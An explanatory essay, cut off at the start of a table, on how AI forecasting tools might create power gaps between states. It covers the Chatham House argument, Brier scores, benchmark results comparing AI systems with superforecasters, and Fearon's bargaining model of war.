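# How AI forecasting could create power gaps between states

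## The claim and the ideas behind it

AI forecasting is the use of artificial intelligence to estimate how likely future events are, such as a government falling this year or a rival accepting a ceasefire on certain terms. Governments have mostly got such estimates from analysts and diplomats. For about two decades, computer models of conflict gave disappointing results, but The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict* describes newer attempts that use machine learning and large language models. RAND, an American think-tank, finished one such system in February 2026. When The Economist asked about Iran, the system estimated a 20% chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year. UN agencies, the Dutch foreign ministry and the EU's diplomatic service already use other systems.

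A *prediction tool* is an AI system that gives probabilities for future events or for another actor's choices. A state with an accurate tool may be able to strike better bargains with a state that has none, or prepare earlier for trouble. A small and mostly speculative literature examines how large that advantage could become and what would follow from it.

### The Chatham House argument

In June 2018 the London policy institute Chatham House published *Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs*. Cummings, Roff and colleagues (2018) wrote in the report that predictive AI could create a "power gap" between actors that have it and actors that do not, "with notably unpredictable results", if the systems become accurate enough and people trust them enough.

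Jacob Parakilas and Hannah Bryce give the reasoning behind the claim in the opening chapter of the Chatham House report. They thought human-level AI was probably decades away, perhaps centuries, and the report as a whole looked only 10 to 15 years ahead. The claim therefore concerns software that informs human officials, who still make the decisions, and does not depend on superhuman machines.

Parakilas and Bryce sort the uses of AI in international politics into three roles. In an *analytical* role, a system searches large amounts of data for patterns. Their example is monitoring the sensors that check compliance with an arms control treaty, which is dull work for people but which a machine can do without tiring. Such a system might raise many false alarms at first, but its accuracy would improve as human specialists corrected it. In a *predictive* role, a system helps policymakers understand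 what may happen next. In an *operational* role, a system acts in the physical world, as a driverless truck or an autonomous weapon does.

The authors expected analytical systems to change how officials see the world, but only modestly. Operational systems faced high legal, ethical and technical hurdles, and the authors thought a military with them might for some time be only slightly more capable than one without. They expected prediction to take longer to mature than analysis, but thought it could have sharper effects because it affects how a government judges the likely results of its options.

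The chapter's main example of prediction is an economic or strategic negotiation in which the parties might use machine learning to forecast each other's positions and tactics. It also mentions forecasts of elections and economic performance, but sets them aside on the ground that they depend more on the quantity of data than on machine learning. It does not explain how a good forecast of the other side's position would lead to a better deal.

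Parakilas and Bryce also gave reasons for caution. Predictive algorithms in 2018 were not reliably more accurate than people, and the two doubted that anyone would ever agree on a single standard of success for prediction. Success is hard to judge from a single case. If a tool gives a coup a 30% chance and the coup happens, the tool may have been wrong, or the less likely outcome may have occurred.

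They also worried about errors that arise when people and machines work together. In May 2016 a Tesla in self-driving mode hit the side of a truck at full speed, killing the Tesla's driver. Its sensors had failed to distinguish the truck's white trailer from the sky, and the car neither braked nor gave a warning. Investigators held the driver responsible for not supervising the system. A human driver would be unlikely to make that mistake, which is partly why a human supervisor may not watch for it. A minister who relies on a forecast could similarly miss a mistake that no analyst would make.

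Their last reservation most weakens the simple picture of one state predicting another's behavior. A negotiation has several parties, each trying to outdo the others, and the opponents may have predictive algorithms of their own. An advantage over an unprepared opponent could shrink or disappear against a prepared one.

### Forecasting, detecting and acting

People can easily credit forecasting with an advantage that came from detection or automation. Suppose satellite images show tanks gathering near a border. Finding the tanks is detection. Putting a 40% probability on an invasion within the month is forecasting. Having a missile battery fire without human input when the tanks cross the border is automation. A state could win the resulting battle because it had better satellites or faster missiles, even if its forecast didn't help.

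In practice, detection and forecasting overlap. *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) in the United States, treats early warning as a source of "decision advantage" because an AI system could give leaders more time to respond to a crisis and allocate resources. Some of that extra time would come from noticing events sooner, which isn't forecasting, and some from correctly forecasting where they lead.

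Political scientists have defined power in several ways. Robert Dahl looked at who prevails when preferences conflict. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added control over which issues come up for decision, and Steven Lukes added the shaping of what people want. For comparing two states, the simplest usable definition of power is the ability to secure better outcomes. The *power gap* is then the difference in the outcomes that two states with otherwise equal resources can secure because one has a better prediction tool. An *equipped state* has an accurate tool and uses it, while an *unequipped state* lacks such a tool or does not use it. The definition includes use because an unused forecast does not improve outcomes.

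A power gap under this definition can be as small as a slightly better tariff schedule. The most extreme gap is what some writers on AI call a decisive strategic advantage, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines as the ability to secure preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to hold that position indefinitely. The Chatham House argument does not require a gap that extreme. The definition is hard to apply because "other resources being equal" almost never holds. States with the best AI also tend to have money, spies and military power, so observers will rarely be able to isolate the contribution of forecasting.

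### The vocabulary of bargaining

Suppose the seller of a used car would accept no less than £8,000, and the buyer would pay up to £9,000. Each figure is a *reservation point*, the worst deal that side would accept rather than walk away. Both people prefer any price between the two figures to no sale, and these prices make up the *bargaining range*. Each person keeps their own figure secret, so it is *private information*, something one side knows about its own strength, costs or aims and the other does not.

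A buyer with a good estimate of the seller's reservation point can offer £8,100 and expect the seller to accept, when they might otherwise have offered £8,600 to be safe. The forecast shifts £500 from the seller to the buyer without making the car any better. But a good forecast can also save a sale, because a buyer who wrongly believes that the seller would take £7,500, and refuses to go higher, loses a deal that both people wanted.

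The seller has a defence even against a buyer who guesses correctly. Suppose a co-owner of the car has signed an instruction forbidding any sale below £8,700. If the seller shows it to the buyer, the buyer has no reason to offer £8,100. This is a *commitment*, an act that binds one side to a course of action and that the other side can see.

International relations scholars apply the same reasoning to war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* summarises the best-known version, from James Fearon's 1995 paper "Rationalist Explanations for War". War destroys things that both sides value, so both would do better to divide what they are fighting over roughly in line with their military strength. Fearon gives two reasons they may fail to do so. Each side has private information about its capabilities and resolve and a motive to exaggerate them, and the sides may be unable to commit to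 the agreement. A prediction tool bears most directly on the private information.

### How to score a forecast

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. *Calibration* is this match between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Measuring it requires many forecasts.

The *Brier score* measures error more directly. As the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets it out, the calculation takes the forecast *f*, a probability between 0 and 1, and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and averages the squared difference over all *N* forecasts:

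Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Suppose the forecaster says 70%. If it rains, her score for that day is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it stays dry, it is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower is better, and squaring makes large errors cost disproportionately more than small ones. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. (Some studies add up the squared errors for the event and for its non-occurrence, which doubles all these figures.)

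Good calibration alone is of little use. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Another forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on a quarter of the days and a 10% chance on the rest. If she is also well calibrated, she scores 0.09, and her forecasts help people decide whether to hold a wedding outdoors. Similarly, a state benefits from a tool that separates likely events from unlikely ones, but gains nothing from one that only gives historical averages its rivals also know.

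The Brier score became a standard measure in geopolitical forecasting through tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran in the 2010s. One question, from September 2011, was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, by members of the Good Judgment Project, one of the competing teams, reports that the team studied more than a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on over 500 events. *Superforecasters* are people whose forecasts are consistently among the most accurate in such tournaments, and they have since become the usual human benchmark for AI forecasting.

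Tournaments partly address Parakilas and Bryce's worry about a standard of success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* points out that the units of the Brier score have no plain meaning, so readers cannot easily tell whether a gap of 0.017 between two forecasters is large or small. Some forecasts in diplomacy also cannot be scored, because a government's reservation point usually stays secret even after the treaty is signed, whereas the inauguration of a Russian president is a public fact that anyone can check a forecast against.

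### Three routes from forecast to advantage

A forecast can improve a state's outcomes by way of the other side's limits, the other side's moves, or the state's own choices.

Forecasting *limits* means estimating the other side's reservation point, as in the car sale. A state that uses AI forecasting to learn roughly how much a trading partner will concede can ask for nearly that much.

Forecasting *moves* means estimating what an opponent will do and when. A goalkeeper who knows that a penalty taker favours the left corner can dive that way early. The penalty taker can counter this by choosing the corner at random with set probabilities, which leaves no pattern to exploit. Game theorists call this a *mixed strategy*, and it limits what prediction can achieve against an opponent who can really randomise.

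Forecasts about a state's *own choices* are usually conditional. A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of an outcome if a given event occurs or somebody takes a given action. For example, a finance ministry might ask for the chance of recession under each of two budgets. The advantage from such forecasts need not come at anyone's expense, and no opponent has a reason to spoil them. The advantage still adds to the power gap, because a state that keeps choosing better policies will in time get better outcomes than one that does not.

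### Later versions of the claim

The World Economic Forum's *How AI changes the way we need to think about international affairs* (2018) reprinted the Chatham House summary within weeks, but few writers have since tried to develop the claim. One did so in a series of online essays written during a summer research project at Stanford. *AI prediction services and risks of war* connects prediction to private information and reservation prices, and compares the case of a great power with the tool facing a small power without it with the case of two great powers facing each other. The author suspects that small powers would be worse at randomising their behaviour, which would widen the asymmetry, but doubts that better prediction would leave states with fewer secrets, since they would work harder to hide and mislead. The closing essay, *Possible worlds after prediction take off*, sketches three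 worlds, in which the best tools belong to one state, several states or nearly everyone. The author found no strong evidence that prediction would dramatically change how states deal with one another, and expects gradual effects.

*The Age of Pre-emptive Power* (Tumin and Edelmann, 2025), from Columbia University, makes a broader version of the claim. It proposes a fourth kind of power, in addition to those described by Dahl, by Bachrach and Baratz, and by Lukes. Tumin and Edelmann begin with "anticipatory influence", the ability to shape the information, options and expectations on which others act. This becomes "pre-emptive power" when a system can also act on its forecasts, alone or with people, so that the intervention comes before the event and many possible futures are ruled out before anyone makes a visible decision. They say a forecast that only appears in a report has limited power.

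That last point supports counting a state as equipped only if it uses its tool. The rest of Tumin and Edelmann's paper is harder to apply to states. It is conceptual, has no data, and takes most of its examples from hospitals, trading floors and self-driving cars. It also treats prediction and automatic action as one process, so when a trading algorithm makes money, we can't tell from the framework whether it predicted the price or traded a few milliseconds faster.

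The fullest recent treatment is *AI and International Security* (2026), by Pruet, Makanju and two other OpenAI employees, who drew on interviews with senior figures in American national security. They describe AI as affecting relations between states through deterrence and the use of force, the resources that national power depends on, and each state's ability to understand its competitors. They list forecasting among the basic functions of statecraft that AI could alter, and say that AI forecasts of world events have recently become about as accurate as those of experts.

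Two of their arguments go beyond the 2018 report. One concerns what they call social secrets, facts about people and institutions that stay hidden partly because human behaviour is hard to predict. Their example is a cabinet's discussion of its war plans. They suggest that, in an extreme case, an AI system might reconstruct roughly what the ministers said without anyone spying on them or leaking anything. A state could then use prediction to learn some of what it would otherwise need espionage to find out, and locks and encryption would not prevent this.

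The other argument concerns how many steps ahead a planner can see. Some moves look attractive but turn out badly several decisions later. Pruet and colleagues call these traps and give the reorganisation of military supply lines as a classic case. Suppose the harm from a trap appears at the fifth step. A side that can evaluate only four steps will walk into it, while a side that can evaluate six can set it on purpose. A modest improvement in foresight would therefore make little difference unless it took a side past the fifth step, where it would make a large one. If this is right, a power gap could open suddenly, whereas the Chatham House report predicted slower and subtler shifts.

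Both arguments describe possibilities. Pruet and colleagues give no example of a government using AI to reconstruct a cabinet discussion or spring such a trap, and they list AI's capacity for "behavioral forecasting and shaping" among the open technical questions. They work for a company that sells these systems, which is a reason to read their larger scenarios with some care, although they decline to predict timelines and stress how little anyone knows. Parakilas later co-wrote *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study of military AI that also lists deep uncertainty about AI's effects among its most important findings.

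Some specialists reject the premise that AI forecasts are good enough to matter. In the Atlantic Council's *AI and the future*, Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who directs the council's technology programmes, says she would not trust today's systems to forecast global affairs, because so much of geopolitics depends on human decisions that follow no predictable pattern.

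## How well AI forecasts world events

Forecasting contests partly test deBlanc-Knowles's doubt. By late 2026 the best AI systems did about as well as strong human forecasters on questions whose answers become public within a few months. There is far less evidence about the forecasts a government would most want, such as how a rival will respond to a particular offer or threat.

### How a forecasting system works

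A large language model will give a probability for an election result if asked. The systems that do best in contests add a program, usually called a scaffold, that takes one or more models through a research process before the system answers. The forecasting company Cassi AI had the top system on a leading benchmark in July 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines how that system works.

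Suppose the question is whether two warring countries will sign a ceasefire by the end of the year. The system breaks this into smaller questions, such as whether the two sides have scheduled talks and how often similar talks have succeeded, and writes search queries. It retrieves recent documents and discards any that are irrelevant or out of date. Several models then estimate the probability of a ceasefire, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces a single estimate.

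Simpler designs can also do well. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs its own bots, each of which gives one model a news summary and a short set of instructions. The model has to note how much time remains, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no, and one way it could be yes. It must also give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

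AI systems' main advantage is how much they can read. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says a system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the pope's travels for another. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He has since changed his mind, but he still finds that they sometimes are overconfident, misapply probability or miss connections that other forecasters would make.

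Developers can also train a bot by having it forecast past events. For an election, they can give it only the information available beforehand, ask for a forecast, change the instructions and ask again. Human forecasters can't train this way because they can't forget who won.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely the rate of respiratory infections in the United States was to halve by 2040. Five minutes later it answered 7%, citing 212 sources. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is encouraging, but the three forecasts can't be scored until 2040 and could all be wrong for the same reason.

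### The ForecastBench result

Karger, Bastani and colleagues created ForecastBench, the benchmark on which Cassi led, because researchers had no standard set of questions for comparing machine forecasters. The questions are about events that have not happened yet, so a model cannot have learned the answers in training.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses two types of question. A computer generates *dataset questions* from regularly updated figures, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent events. *Market questions* come from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, and from other forecasting platforms. They often concern one-off events. Language models are very good at looking up data and working out historical frequencies, so the institute considers market questions in some ways the better test of human-like judgment.

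In October 2025 it was unclear when AI would catch up with the best human forecasters. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) cites the statistician Nate Silver, who expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected one or two. On 16 July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had probably caught up.

The superforecasters still had the best overall score, so the institute tested whether their lead over each system could be due to chance. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 means that if the superforecasters and the system were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a lead at least that large 14% of the time. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they rule out chance. None of the leads met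 that threshold, but this doesn't show that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters.

Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. On a preliminary leaderboard for dataset questions alone, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. The institute warned that the margins of error overlapped a lot and that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

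*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers usually define superforecaster-level accuracy as the accuracy of several experts' combined forecasts, and that an AI system that reaches this level still cannot predict the future with certainty.

The comparison's main weakness is the age of the human forecasts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, reports that 39 superforecasters gave their forecasts once, on 21 July 2024. The newer AI systems have answered entirely different questions.

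The institute compares superforecasters and Cassi on market questions by measuring how far each beats or trails the market price. On the 57 market questions from 2024 with known answers, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003. Lower scores are better, so the superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173. Cassi beat the market by 0.0220 on later questions.

This comparison is fair only if beating the market by a given margin was equally hard in both periods. Dominus found that the average entrant does better relative to the market when the price is close to 50%, so the difficulty may depend on the mix of questions. But correcting for that mix changed the superforecasters' margin by only about 0.0006. Markets may also have become harder to beat since 2024 as more people trade with AI, which this correction would not account for.

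The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), a review of the field from mid-November, still cited the July comparison.

### People and machines on the same questions

Metaculus runs contests in which people and bots answer the same questions over the same months. The best known is the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, such as who will win Nepal's election or whether the United States will attack Iran. In spring 2026 people took the first two places and Preseen's system came third. Metaculus users then estimated a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer cup, and one did on 5 September. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to an Economist article republished in the Hindustan Times.

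The cup is weaker evidence than it appears. It had only fifty questions, so luck could have greatly affected the results, and the human entrants may not be the world's best forecasters. Entrants also earn more points the longer their forecasts stay close to the truth, which may favour a machine that can revisit every question each day. De Neufville compares these contests to exhibition matches.

FutureEval, a separate Metaculus series, compares bots with professional forecasters more carefully. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus hid the professionals' answers from the bots. It then combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and did the same for the ten bots that had performed best on the other questions.

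The teams' scores depend on the probability each gave to what happened, and zero means they did equally well. For example, if the Pros gave 50% to an event that happened and the bots gave it 41%, the bots would score about −20 on that question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bot team's average score for each season.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros |
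|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots made no visible progress for four seasons, then almost closed the gap with the Pros. In spring 2026 the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The 95% confidence interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the data are consistent with a small lead for either side. The gap was even smaller in summer (p = 0.935).

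Individual Pros did better against the bots than these team scores suggest. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. The bot team does well partly because combining forecasts cancels out some of the individual bots' errors. In the spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding many weaker bots made the result worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

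### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment disputed the July announcement. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but later evidence is relevant to several of its objections.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the institute for comparing improving AI systems with two-year-old forecasts from people who worked largely alone and barely updated their answers. The company says its superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts as news comes in, and it cites trials from the Good Judgment Project in which teams beat individuals. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch calls for a contest in which AI and human forecasters get the same questions, start time, information and scoring rules.

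*Not So Fast* also noted that the Pros had won every Metaculus season by a large margin. That fairly described the results published by July, but neither the spring results, published in September, nor the summer results, published in December, showed a clear human lead. These contests avoid the problem of the old baseline because people and bots answered the same questions in the same months.

Even if the bots have caught up with the Metaculus Pros, they could still be behind a team of Good Judgment superforecasters. Hatch had already pointed out that the Pros are not Good Judgment superforecasters, who work in teams and must answer at least 100 questions on the company's public site before it will consider them.

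Another complaint is that benchmark questions differ from the ones forecasting clients ask. Good Judgment gives two examples of ForecastBench market questions: whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment's clients ask about new geopolitical situations for which there is little data. FutureEval includes geopolitical questions, but it also includes others, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. A single average across all of them could hide a weakness in geopolitics.

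AI systems may be copying the market, which is the objection that matters most for a power gap. ForecastBench gives entrants a recent market price for each market question. In an earlier analysis, the institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. A state gains little from a tool that repeats a public price, since its rivals can look it up too.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test of forecasts of US interest rate decisions. The AI system did no better than the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's dipped below 90%. One correct forecast at 100% is weak evidence of skill, though Good Judgment says its forecasters have consistently beaten the market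 on these decisions.

Dominus tested the copying objection on more than 420,000 forecasts. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day the forecasts were due. None did significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests, since a few of 527 entries would appear to beat the price by luck. That price was ten days newer than the one entrants had seen, which made the test slightly harder. However, 204 of 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying the older price.

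Cassi's and the superforecasters' entries came closest to beating the market. There is a case for testing the two separately, because both sides of the dispute had singled them out before Dominus ran the analysis. Tested that way, each shows a significant lead over the market. Cassi therefore probably adds some information to the market price, though it may also have looked up newer prices. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, and some mentioned them in their reasoning.

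Some developers report large profits from betting against these markets. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94m on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. This shows that some prices were wrong and that a machine helped find them, but it doesn't prove that the machine is more accurate than the best human forecasters. Alexander thinks speed explains much of the profit, because a bot can check hundreds of markets a week and bet only when it finds a mispriced one. Successful traders are also more likely to make the news than the many who lost money.

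### Conditional and causal questions

Nearly all of these scores come from questions about what will happen. But a government choosing a policy needs conditional forecasts, such as the chance that a rival will readmit weapons inspectors if the government offers to lift sanctions.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Alexander reported this in November 2026 after talking to people at the institute, but he gave no scores. He said the systems did not seem to fully understand what a conditional question was. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, but would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person. The institute was preparing a new test, with results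 due in a few months.

Companies already sell conditional forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a product that forecasts outcomes with and without the condition together, so that the two answers are consistent, though both can still be wrong. Conditional forecasts are also harder to check, because if a government never makes an offer to a rival, nobody finds out how the rival would have responded.

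Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a government about what its own action would do. Suppose governments usually offer to lift sanctions only when they have private signs that the other side is ready to cooperate. Inspectors will then often return after an offer, so a good forecaster will say they are likely to return if an offer is made. But an offer made without those signs might achieve nothing. The government needs a *causal forecast*, which estimates the difference the offer itself would make.

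Specifying more of the circumstances can bring a forecast closer to a causal one. A system could estimate the result of an offer separately for cases with and without a recent ceasefire, an election or an economic crisis. Ten such yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask a person to estimate but feasible for a machine. Alexander says at least one company tries something similar, but that no study has measured how well it works.

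The institute's researchers use *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build rival civilisations. They can load a saved game, change one decision and play it again to see that decision's effect, which is impossible in real diplomacy. Researchers could use the game to measure how much less accurate AI systems are on conditional and causal questions than on ordinary ones.

### Distant, rare and secret events

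The Metaculus Cup covers events up to about four months ahead, while an alliance or a weapons programme may take decades to produce benefits. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years. Capable AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

There is a little evidence on how well people forecast years ahead. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where specialists had no advantage in the shorter forecasts. The study was small, forecasters had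 little time to think, and the researchers deliberately chose topics that change slowly. The results suggest that some distant events are partly predictable, but a tool's record over four months may not show which ones.

Rare events cause a different problem, because a forecaster can be badly wrong about them and barely lose any points. Suppose the true chance of war between two countries is 1% a year. One forecaster says 1% and another says 3%. Their expected Brier scores differ by only (0.03 − 0.01)² = 0.0004, which would be very hard to detect in a contest with a few hundred questions. Yet the difference matters to a government planning its defences. If the risk is the same and independent each year, the chance of at least one war in *T* years is

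1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ

where *f* is the annual probability. Over 25 years this comes to 22% for the first forecaster and 53% for the second.

Technological surprises can also be strategically important. Alexander says top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance that year of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. A state that relied on such forecasts could underestimate how quickly a rival's technology was improving.

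Forecasting systems work largely from documents, and a decision that a leader has shared with only a few aides may leave almost no trace in them. Each contest season has only a few questions about such decisions, such as the cup's question about an American attack on Iran, so a system could do badly on all of them and still win with good forecasts of oil prices and elections.

Contests also rarely test a forecaster against an opponent who is trying to deceive it. The officials who published Ethiopia's election results had no reason to mislead Preseen's system, but a foreign ministry preparing for a negotiation may have reason to leak a false position, and a system that reads news reports will take in the false story too. A high score in a Metaculus contest is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the same system would be against a government that knew it was being watched.

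### Forecasting armed conflict

Forecasts of war need to be compared with a simple rule, such as always predicting no change. That rule will be right about most countries, because most countries at peace this month will be at peace next month and most wars will continue. But it will miss every new war, which is when a warning would be most useful.

Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo run VIEWS, a system that forecasts deaths from armed conflict month by month, up to three years ahead. Such a system adds information only to the extent that it is more accurate than predicting no change. An average score across all countries can hide a failure to meet that standard, because the many peaceful countries are easy to predict. Separate scores for wars that start, escalate or end would be more useful to a government.

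People, too, struggle to beat simple rules. Tetlock and colleagues recall that experts in an earlier study had trouble beating historical rates when they forecast changes in leadership and policy, as well as economic indicators.

Language models may be good at some kinds of conflict forecasting. Some of ForecastBench's dataset questions come from ACLED, a database of political violence, and many AI systems now probably beat superforecasters on dataset questions overall. But the institute's July announcement combines the questions about violence with others about share prices and Wikipedia, so it doesn't show how well the systems forecast violence. A system could also score well by recognising that a violent region will stay violent, without being able to tell which peaceful country is about to have a war.

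### How much better forecasts could get

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially those working in teams with simple automated tools. They think that much of the remaining error is irreducible because it comes from chance in the events themselves, and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit of accuracy. If they are right, a state with the best AI could have a large advantage over one that forecasts badly, but little advantage in accuracy over one with a good human team.

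AI's parity with people in 2026 is consistent with this prediction, because Kapoor and Narayanan did not rule out parity. But AI would also have to reach parity before taking a large lead. The bot team's score against the Pros hardly changed between spring and summer 2026, which could be the start of a plateau, but two seasons are too few to tell. In July 2026 Alexander expected a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two.

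Human forecasters already use AI for research, which complicates the test. If the "simple automated tools" in the prediction come to include a language model as good as the best bots, a human team could match the bots by copying the model's forecasts. A fair test would have to specify in advance which tools the human team could use.

Daniel Reeves has argued that there is a low limit on how accurate forecasts can be. In 2010, he and his co-authors found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on American football games and 6% on films' box office takings. The simple models may already have captured most of what anyone could know about the outcomes in advance.

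Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sport is a poor guide to politics. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because people don't want to watch a game with an obvious winner. Nobody arranges world politics to be uncertain. In Reeves's sports data, the markets beat the Brier score for answering 50% to everything by about 0.04. The Metaculus Pros beat it by about 0.13 on their questions. The comparison shows that the limit found in sport doesn't apply to geopolitics, but it doesn't show how much anyone could improve on the Pros.

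Alexander then tries to estimate how much forecasting could still improve. He imagines a prediction market that gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen, and asks what probability the best possible AI would give. If AI improves on the best people by as much as markets improved on simple models, his estimate is 54%. If the improvement matches the lead that Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, has over ordinary superforecasters, it is 56%. An analogy with chess, where machines kept improving long after they beat the world champion, gives 62%.

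He admits that some of these figures rest on rough arithmetic, and the result depends largely on the choice of analogy. He gives about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters. Even if his highest estimate is right, a state with such AI would still be uncertain about any single crisis, so its advantage would show up mainly over many decisions.

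## Predicting how much the other side will concede

A prediction tool could estimate the other side's reservation point, the worst deal it would accept. How useful that estimate is depends on how the two sides bargain.

### Fearon's model

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the example of two people who can share $100 if they agree how to split it. If they don't agree, they can pay $20 each to fight, with an even chance of winning the $100. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each, so the bargaining range contains every split that gives both more than $30.

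In the general version, states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a territory they could divide. A demands a share *x*. If B accepts, A gets *x* and B gets 1 − *x*. If B refuses, they fight, and A wins the whole prize with probability *p*. War costs A an amount cA and costs B an amount cB. On average, then, war gives A *p* − cA and gives B 1 − *p* − cB. B does at least as well by accepting as by fighting if

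*x* ≤ *p* + cB

A can therefore get at most *p* + cB without a war, and it should settle for no less than *p* − cA. The bargaining range lies between these two figures.

Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of the prize. A government that cares little about an island has a high cB even if a war over it would do little damage. Estimating cB therefore partly means estimating how much the other government cares about the prize.

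If A knew both *p* and cB, it would demand exactly *p* + cB, B would accept, and there would be no war. If A doesn't know cB, a bigger demand gets A more if B accepts but makes B more likely to refuse. Fearon proves that if A's own costs are low enough, its best demand carries some risk of war.

A would learn little by asking B what it would fight for. If A demanded less when B sounded determined, B would try to sound determined whether or not it would fight. In July 1914, the German foreign secretary wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to bluff, so the warning barely changed their minds.

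A prediction tool could help by giving A evidence that does not depend on what B says, although B can also try to distort the tool's predictions.

### An example with numbers

Suppose, purely for illustration, that A would win a war with probability 0.6 and that war would cost it 0.1. B knows its own cost, but A knows only that B's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4.

If A demands 0.6, B will accept even if war would cost it nothing. If A demands more, B will fight if its cost is less than *x* − 0.6, and the chance of this is (*x* − 0.6)/0.4. War is worth 0.5 to A, so A's average payoff is

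(chance of war × 0.5) + (chance of peace × *x*)

A's expected payoff is highest when A demands 0.75. Suppose A asks for 0.76 instead. If B would have accepted 0.75, its cost of fighting is between 0.15 and 0.4, so there is a 4% chance that the extra 0.01 will make it fight. A would then get 0.5 instead of 0.75. The expected loss is 4% of 0.25, or 0.01, which cancels out the gain.

With a demand of 0.75, war follows in 37.5% of cases. A averages 0.656 and B averages 0.278. War destroys the remaining 0.066.

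Now suppose A has a tool that reveals B's cost exactly. A demands 0.6 plus that cost, and B always accepts, so there are no wars. A's average rises to 0.80, and B's falls to 0.20, which is no better than B would do by fighting. Of A's 0.144 gain, 0.066 comes from avoiding the costs of war and 0.078 comes out of B's share.

Less accurate tools have more surprising effects.

| What A's tool reveals about B's cost | Cases that end in war | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
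|---|---|---|---|
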